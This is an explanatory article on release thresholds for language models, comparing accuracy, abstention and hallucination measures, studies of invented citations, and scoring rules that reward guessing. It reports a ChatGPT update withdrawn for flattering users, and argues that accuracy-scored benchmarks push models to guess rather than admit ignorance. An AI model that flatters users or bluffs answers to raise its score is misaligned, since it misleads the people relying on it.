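# Trade-offs between accuracy and abstention in language model release thresholds

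## Release thresholds and the three possible outcomes of a question

A release threshold is the result that a language model, or a system built around one, must reach on a defined test before an organisation puts it to a given use. Language models are programs that produce text from patterns in very large bodies of writing. They answer questions about law, medicine or engineering in fluent prose, but some of those answers are false. These errors, called hallucinations, range from a wrong date to a court case that never took place.

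Many tests of factual knowledge report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying that it does not know. Accuracy treats an abstention and a wrong answer alike, but the difference may matter a lot to a hospital or a law firm. A release threshold can set a minimum for right answers or a maximum for wrong ones, and the choice can change which model goes into use. Longer documents bring other faults, such as invented sources and missing facts, but the basic measures come from tests of separate questions.

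### Who sets a release threshold

Developers can set thresholds for their own launches, though they have not always done so for hallucination. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes how OpenAI reviewed its models at the time. Some of its safety tests could block a launch, and most of those dealt with harm by malicious users. The company had used its hallucination tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". After the withdrawal, it committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even if it had to rely on indirect measures or expert judgement. The post gives no figure that a model would have to reach.

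A buyer, such as a hospital that licenses a note-writing tool, can choose its own threshold. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests in its guidance on generative AI that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system. It links this advice to several risks, including "confabulation", its word for hallucination. It also suggests that contracts with suppliers specify quality standards, which could include the buyer's threshold.

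The European Union's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before they reach the market. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page as of July 2026, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A separate article requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act sets no figure for the thresholds or the accuracy level.

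Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) analyse that gap from a legal and technical perspective in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* They point out that "accuracy" in the Act is an umbrella term for how well a system does its job, not the share of correct answers. Providers must list the metrics they used and justify them. The technical standards now in draft will probably prescribe procedures but leave open which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which data to test on and where to set the threshold. Each of these choices involves a judgement about which errors matter most. Their running example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always reports its absence could score about as high without ever finding a case.

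### The threshold for a single answer

An answer threshold, written *t*, is the probability of being right above which a model should answer a question and below which it should abstain. If *t* is 0.85, a model answers when it estimates its chance of being right at 0.9 and says that it does not know when it estimates it at 0.8. The answer threshold applies to every question, during the test and after release, whereas an organisation applies a release threshold once for each model and use, based on the results of a whole test.

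Developers can build an answer threshold into a system by training the model itself to choose between an answer and "I don't know", or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate component that estimates whether each answer is correct and withholds the doubtful ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. In either case, the system needs a usable estimate of its own reliability, a property called calibration.

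A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Likewise, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance.

If a model is overconfident, an answer threshold of 0.85 lets through answers that are right much less than 85% of the time, so some methods choose the cut-off by counting actual errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. It starts with an error budget for the whole system, for instance that at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong. This is the sort of limit that a release threshold expresses. To meet the budget, the procedure sets an answer threshold, which is a cut-off on the model's uncertainty about a single question. It tries a range of cut-offs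 on questions with known answers and counts the errors among the answers that each would let through. It then keeps the most permissive cut-off for which a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stays within the budget.

Usage of the term "release threshold" varies. Terven and colleagues use it for the cut-off on a single answer, because an answer that clears it is released to the user. This is the answer threshold defined above.

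### Right, wrong and abstained

A test that permits abstention has three possible outcomes for each question. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions in which each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI says the aim is to answer as many questions as possible while minimizing incorrect answers.

Responses do not always fit neatly into correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a 6,000-question test from the company Artificial Analysis, adds a grade for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without a reliable source counts as not attempted. So does a reply in which the model says it does not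 know but suggests two possible names, even if one of them is right. Terven and colleagues used no partial grade. They counted empty or cut-off replies as errors, and their automatic matching could mark a valid answer wrong if its wording was missing from the list of accepted answers. Grading rules like these affect every measure calculated from the grades, so anyone who sets a release threshold has to settle them first.

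Jackson and colleagues told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A model without this instruction may abstain less often, and its results then apply to a different use.

If partly correct answers are ignored, three counts are enough to define all the common measures. Let *C* be the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *D* the number of questions the model declined, so the total is *N* = *C* + *W* + *D*. Suppose two models take the same test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Model B gets 650 right and 50 wrong and declines the other 300.

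| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | 70% | 65% |
| Coverage | (*C* + *W*) / *N* | 100% | 70% |
| Selective error | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 30% | 7.1% |
| Wrong answers per question asked | *W* / *N* | 30% | 5% |
| AA hallucination rate | *W* / (*W* + *D*) | 100% | 14.3% |
| Net score | (*C* − *W*) / *N* | 40% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong, so it measures the risk to a user who has just received an answer. The number of wrong answers per question asked measures the volume of error across the whole workload. The AA hallucination rate, named after Artificial Analysis, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Where a test has partly correct answers, Jackson and colleagues include them in that denominator.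 The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which penalizes each error by one point.

On the same test, Model A passes a release rule that requires 68% accuracy, and Model B fails it. Under a rule that allows at most 10% selective error, Model B passes and Model A fails. An organisation that imposed both conditions would release neither model.

The two models could be the same model with different answer thresholds. If Model A's developer added a filter that withheld the model's 300 least certain answers, and 250 of these were wrong and 50 right, the result would be Model B. The filter lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points but removes five wrong answers for every right one. Under a release rule based on accuracy alone, the filtered model would rank lower.

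Accuracy equals coverage × (1 − selective error), which for Model B is 0.70 × 0.929, or 65%. A model can therefore lose accuracy by answering fewer questions or by getting a larger share of its answers wrong, and the accuracy figure alone does not separate the two causes.

A model can lower its selective error by answering only the easiest questions. Terven and colleagues note that selective error is undefined for a system that always abstains, since there are no answers to divide by. Such a system is useless, but its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Every model in that test attempted at least 42% of the questions. A ceiling on selective error still needs a minimum for coverage or accuracy alongside it.

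The AA hallucination rate can mislead in both directions. A model that always answers has a rate of 100% if it makes any mistake, so a model with 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score far worse than Model B's 14.3%, although Model B made five times as many errors. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking placed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%. A model could get a rate that low while knowing very little, by declining nearly every question.

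### Hallucination rates with different denominators

A published "hallucination rate" may be the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, by the questions answered or by the questions not answered correctly, and the results can differ widely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports SimpleQA results for two of its models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. For the newer model, wrong answers come to 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it answered and 33% of the questions it did not get right. For o4-mini, the rates are 75%, 76% and 99%. Because o4-mini almost always answers, its first two rates are nearly the same, but the third is much higher.

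*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the AA hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, but these cannot be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model failed to get right, so it gave incorrect answers to about 40% of all questions. Subtracting this 40% from the 54% accuracy gives roughly the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

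For any model whose accuracy is known, multiplying the AA hallucination rate by one minus the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers per question asked. Without the accuracy, or another figure that determines the three counts, a reader cannot convert the rate or compare it with one that uses a different denominator.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, a different model leads on each of three measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its AA hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and just under 5% wrong. Leaving partly correct answers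 aside, selective error is about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Of these two models, only Claude Fable 5.1 would pass a release rule that required 65% accuracy on this test, and only Gemini 4 Carbon would pass one that capped selective error at 10%.

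## Fabrications, citation errors and omissions

A short factual question has one answer, so a grader can usually mark a response as right, wrong or abstained. A report makes many claims, and a single sentence can state a true fact while citing a source that does not exist. Anyone setting a release threshold for documents therefore has to decide which faults count and whether to count them per claim, per citation or per document.

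A model can also abstain within a document by leaving out a claim it cannot support. The result looks like ordinary text, so a grader has no refusal to record. If the missing claim was important, the document has an omission.

### Five kinds of fault

Suppose a model receives a file of clinical trial reports and writes a summary of the evidence on a blood-pressure drug, with references. The summary could contain any of these faults:

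| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The summary cites a 2021 trial that never took place | Search for the title in bibliographic databases |
| Misidentified or misquoted source | The summary cites a real trial but gives the wrong co-authors or alters a quotation | Compare the reference or quotation with the original |
| Unsupported citation | The summary claims that the drug is safe for children and cites a real trial that enrolled only adults | Read the source |
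| Ungrounded statement | The summary gives the drug's price, which appears nowhere in the file | Compare the statement with the file |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the kidney damage that one trial found | Compare the summary with a list of what it should contain |

A citation error is any fault in a reference, including an invented, misidentified or misquoted source, or one that does not support the claim it is cited for. A fabrication is content that is presented as fact or as a source but has no basis in the world or in the documents supplied. Every invented source is a fabrication, but listing the wrong co-author for a real paper does not make the paper a fabrication. A model's citation error rate can therefore be much higher than its rate of invented sources.

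Suppose a summary correctly says that a drug lowers blood pressure but cites an invented trial. A grader has to record separate verdicts for the claim and the citation. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, uses an automated grader that judges the citation only against the sources the report cited and the claim against all the available evidence. The sentence would pass a release rule that counts false claims and fail one that counts invented sources. It would not mislead a reader about the drug, but she could not use the citation to check it, and she might copy the citation into her own work.

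A true statement that is missing from the source file is also hard to classify. If the summary adds the correct price of the drug, the statement is ungrounded, but it is not a fabrication because it has a basis in the world. This may do no harm in a general briefing. In a summary of a patient's records, however, adding an unrecorded allergy would be an error even if the patient had it, because a doctor would assume it came from the records. A summary can also be grounded but false if it repeats a mistake in the file.

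Some references mix real and invented details, so a test needs a rule for which ones count as fabricated. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no indexed paper. If the title was real but no identifier, such as a DOI, led to that paper, they called it a partial match. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Under this rule, a reference with a real title and invented co-authors is not a fabrication, although some readers would call it one.

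Web links raise a similar problem, because a dead link may point to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the link as invented if the archive had no copy. This misclassifies dead links to real pages that the archive never copied.

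### How graders check documents

Failing to find a title in a database does not prove that the source is invented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search, of two large bibliographic databases, matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread. After a language model filtered out the non-academic sources and cleaned up the titles, 1.54% still had no match, and the team searched Google Scholar for those. Because even papers from before ChatGPT contained references that no search could match, the team treated the rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the rise above it.

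This method estimates how many references in a whole literature are invented, but it cannot show which unmatched references in a given paper are invented, so a person has to check them. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. A release test is much smaller, so a person can review every unmatched reference.

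A grader has to read the source to check whether it supports a claim. Language models can do some of this work, as can simpler programs that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses such a program to check scientific claims. The researchers first split each claim into conditions, such as the patient group and the outcome. The program then marked each condition as supported, contradicted or missing from the evidence, and a claim counted as supported only if the evidence backed all its critical conditions. The researchers chose strict cut-offs because they regarded false support as the most serious error.

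Grounding checks work similarly, but compare the text with supplied documents instead of a cited source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies one to deep research systems, in which several models search the web, pass notes to each other and write a long report with citations. For each sentence, a language model extracts the relevant passages from the notes and decides whether they fully support it. If they do not, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If they do, the grader checks whether those passages had citations and whether the sentence carries over the right ones, so a supported claim that lacks a reference is not counted as a hallucination. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that assembled the final report introduced about 85% of the report's errors. Roughly 31% of those were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes.

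Automated graders also make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences under the same scheme, and the automated verdict matched the human one in 76% of cases. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%. The human annotators also disagreed with each other on some sentences, and a third person had to decide.

Fixed rules can reduce reliance on such a grader. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, compared details of generated references, such as year and page numbers, with database records. Simple matching rules settled 93.6% of these comparisons, and a language model judged the rest. A person who rechecked 521 of the model's verdicts agreed with 80.4% of them. An error rate of one in five matters less when the model judges few of the items, but it could easily decide whether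 a system meets a limit of 1% or 2%.

Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to check. A grader needs an independent list of what the document should contain, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which three models searched for articles on a topic and missed more than 60% of the relevant ones. Someone who checked only the articles the models found would not have noticed the omissions.

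### Rates per citation and per document

If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented and errors are independent, a document with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented source (1 − 0.99³⁰). With 100 citations, the chance is 63%. To keep it below 5% for a document with 30 citations, the rate per citation would have to be below about 0.17%, or roughly one in 600.

Invented sources may cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject may invent several in the same document. For a given error rate per citation, clustering reduces the number of documents with invented sources but increases the number of invented sources in each. Suppose that in 5% of documents each citation has a 20% chance of being invented, and no chance in the rest. The average rate per citation is still 1%, but only about 5% of documents are affected. With 30 citations each, those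 documents contain about six invented sources on average.

Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 papers and scored up to nine fields for each. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. If the errors had been independent, only about 23% of references would have been fully correct, given about eight applicable fields per reference. The errors clustered partly because a model sometimes described the wrong paper, which made the author, title and venue wrong together.

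Invented references seem to be spread fairly widely across published papers. An audit by Topaz's group, published in *The Lancet*, covered 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper, according to the technology news site The Decoder. There was some clustering, since random scatter would have put almost every invented reference in a different paper. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Zhao and colleagues also found that most affected papers had only a few. On the preprint server arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points.

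An error rate per citation shows how much checking and correction a set of documents will need. Someone who plans to file or publish a whole document may care more about the chance that it contains any invented source. A release threshold based on the rate per citation does not limit that chance unless it also accounts for document length and how invented sources cluster within documents.

### Models without web search

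Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it from memory, without web search. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave an invented paper, 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, and 30.9% gave a real paper with a working identifier. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to answer.

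Many references to real papers had errors. Among those with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the others were invented. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. The five models first released in 2026 did better, with 31.8% of responses fully correct and 35.3% invented.

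As with short questions, the ranking of models depends on how abstentions are counted. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, invented papers in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest rate, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, rarely declined, and its invention rate was about 13% whether measured per request or per reference supplied. A release rule that limits inventions per request would favour Opus 4.8, while one that limits them per reference supplied would favour Sonnet 4.5.

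These rates may not apply to ordinary writing. For 50 of the 69 passages, the published paper itself contained an invented reference, so the sample may be unusually difficult. The prompts also required full bibliographic details. However, the test was lenient in that Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

Authors made reference errors long before language models existed. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, an early study, puts the share of inaccurate references in the peer-reviewed literature at between 4% and 48%. By comparison, 93% of the references ChatGPT supplied were inaccurate, including the 47% that were fabricated.

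### Models with web search

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. A program tested the links, and a language model judged topic and support after the team had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

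For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links worked and 93.7% of pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of citations supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%. Both models would have passed a release test that checked only for working links, with almost the same score.

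More searching seemed to make citations less well supported. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its tools no more than twice per question, 78.6% of its citations passed the support check. At a limit of 150 uses, 16.7% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

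Some of the failures may come from the scoring. The judge gave no credit if the cited page contradicted a claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so some of the claims counted as failures were true. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. The support scores are therefore a poor measure of how many statements in the reports were false, but they show how often a reader could not confirm a sentence from its citation.

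Language models with web search still invent some sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the links given by ten models and research agents with web search, most of which were older than the systems Onweller and colleagues tested. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links had probably never existed. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight simpler systems, but almost all of that gap came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

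Invented links are fairly easy to remove. In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors. It also tests only whether a page exists, so it would miss the unsupported citations that were the main fault in Onweller and colleagues' study. A near-zero limit on invented links looks achievable with current tools, but every model Onweller and colleagues tested would have failed a similar limit on unsupported citations.

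### Why audits of published papers disagree

Audits of published papers measure the errors that remain after authors, editors and reviewers have had a chance to check the references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025 invented references accounted for 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, they accounted for 0.27%.

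The *Lancet* audit also used PubMed Central, but it found only one invented reference in about 24,000. Part of the gap is because this audit went back to January 2023, when invented references were rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

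Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the methods. Topaz's group counted individual references it had identified as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured the rise in references they could not find. Practical Neurology, a medical magazine, notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. The audit estimated how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if other kinds of untraceable reference also became more common after 2022. The true rate may lie between the two estimates, and a release threshold copied from either would be comparable only if it used the same counting method.

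### Why models invent references

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace some false answers to facts that appear only once in the training data. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, but it cannot work out unseen facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much the data leaves out.

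In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining alone, a model's rate of false answers about facts such as birthdays will be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

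Kalai and colleagues say that facts appearing only once in the training data do not account for invented references. Authors and publishers want their work noticed, so a typical paper appears on the author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of other papers. Few papers should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent references. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate and allows for other causes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models represent what they have read. A language model's neural network recalls publication titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. They infer that few papers appear only once from how publishing works, without counting appearances in the training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

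How often a paper is mentioned probably still has some effect. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers and 82.0% for rarely cited ones, although famous papers may also be easier to find by web search. The study also supports comparing references with a database. The share of references correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3% when the models revised them using records that a program had fetched from bibliographic databases.

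## How scoring rules reward guessing or abstaining

A model may lack a fact because of gaps in its training data, but it could still answer "I don't know." On a test, the scoring rule determines whether that answer receives a higher or lower score than a guess.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of an unknown birthday, where guessing September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and saying "I don't know" has none.

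Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If one of those answers is correct, at least one must have some chance of earning a point. The proof assumes that abstentions always score zero, which is false for questions whose correct answer is "unknown". BBQ, a test of social bias, has many such questions. One describes two people of different religions who ran from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

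Guessing can raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test. A model that picks at random on 300 questions with four options each would get about 75 right. Blind guesses rarely succeed on open questions, but a model often has a partial idea of the answer, so guessing can still raise its accuracy. In the earlier example, Model A got only 50 of its 300 extra answers right, which still put its accuracy five percentage points above Model B's.

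### The error penalty and the answer threshold

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the error penalty. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

A model should answer if this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (1 + *L*) > *L*, so the answer threshold is

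*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Error penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |

An organisation that wants answers only when the model is at least 95% sure should set *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers. On a test with four options per question, a penalty of one third of a point gives a random guess an expected score of zero. A candidate who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right, so guessing still raises their expected score.

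The decision rule predates language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* deals with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of the best answer falls below a threshold that depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. Kalai and colleagues cite the paper as a classic source for using error penalties to control abstention.

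Rewarding abstention can have the same effect. In Kalai and colleagues' experiments, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it has a better than 75% chance of being right, the same threshold as for *L* = 3. The two rules also rank models identically, because subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this rule into the other.

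With an error penalty alone, abstaining costs nothing, but a user who gets no answer may have to wait or search elsewhere. A test can reflect this by charging *a* points for each abstention. A model should then answer if *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than −*a*, which gives

*p* > (*L* − *a*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. If *a* equals *L*, the rule penalizes an abstention as much as a wrong answer and the threshold is zero, as it is under accuracy scoring.

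Both formulas assume that the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. Suppose *L* is 3 and an overconfident model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true figure is 60%. It will answer, because 80% is above the threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Penalized scores for a whole test

The penalized score per question asked is (*C* − *L* × *W*) / *N*, where *C* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers, *N* the number of questions, and *L* the penalty for each wrong answer. This equals accuracy when *L* = 0 and the net score when *L* = 1. The table gives the scores for Model A (700 right, 300 wrong) and Model B (650 right, 50 wrong).

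| Error penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.20 |

Model B has the higher score once *L* exceeds 0.2. When *L* is 0.2, the answer threshold is one in six, the same as the share of the 300 extra answers that Model A got right. An organisation would prefer Model A only if it thought a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

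A model that never answers scores zero under any error penalty. Model A scores below zero once *L* exceeds 2.33 (700/300), and Model B only when *L* exceeds 13 (650/50). In general, a model scores below zero when the share of its answers that are right is lower than *t*. A release rule that requires a score of at least zero with *L* = 3 therefore limits selective error to 25%. Requiring a higher score also sets a minimum for accuracy, because a model cannot score 0.3 without getting at least 30% of the questions right.

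Penalising abstentions favours Model A, which never abstains. The two models then tie at *L* = 0.2 + 1.2*a*, so when *a* = 0.5, Model B leads only if *L* exceeds 0.8.

### The claim that benchmarks encourage hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy helps explain why models still hallucinate despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They claim that most influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give no credit for abstaining. Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so their choices favour models that guess. The argument appeared in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

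Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams with no such option, and SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors might get 5 or 6, so WildBench may also reward guessing.

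The ten tests are not a random sample. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, runs hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as an answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at the leaderboard that HELM features first, because people tend to rely on a few headline scores rather than the full results. Another of the ten tests, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. But a model that got every question wrong would still have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

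There is less evidence that developers select models by these scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI have published results on several of the same tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* also highlights accuracy, reporting a score of 82.7% on a test of command-line work. Publishing a score shows that a company considers it good publicity, but not that the company rejected a more cautious version of the model for scoring lower.

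To illustrate the incentive, Kalai and colleagues reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a version in which they told the models in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule not stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Scoring rule not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
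| Only right answers earn credit | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Only right answers earn credit | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Both models are now old, but the results show how much abstention can affect accuracy. When the prompt made clear that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its lower accuracy under the ordinary prompt therefore came from more frequent abstention rather than less knowledge. The instruction raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra guesses were right. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini has the higher penalized score for any *L* above about 0.08.

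Kalai and colleagues do not think that adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because a cautious model would still lose points on all the tests that reward guessing. They propose changing the main tests so that each question includes its scoring rule, a format they call an open rubric. For example, a question might come with the rule that a wrong answer loses three points and an abstention loses none. Developers could then run the same test with several penalties, including zero, to see whether a model guesses when there is no penalty for errors and abstains when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

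### Objections to the causal claim

Scoring by accuracy mathematically rewards guessing, but this does not establish how many of current models' hallucinations result from that incentive. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect depends on how developers respond to the scores.

In an experiment with four models, Kalai and colleagues found that a check for consistent answers reduced both errors and accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to reject the check, though the experiment does not show that any developer has done so. The study also did not directly test how scoring rules affect hallucination. Such a test would select among several versions of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often the chosen versions hallucinate.

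The SimpleQA example fits the causal claim poorly. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on that test than the older o4-mini, so SimpleQA accuracy cannot have determined the decision to release it. GPT-5-mini may still have done better on other tests that reward guessing.

Differences between models are also hard to explain by benchmarks alone. On the AA-Omniscience test in April 2026, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had an AA hallucination rate of 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%, according to Jackson and colleagues' ranking and Artificial Analysis. Both companies faced the same public benchmarks, so much of the gap probably comes from other influences, such as each developer's training methods and priorities.

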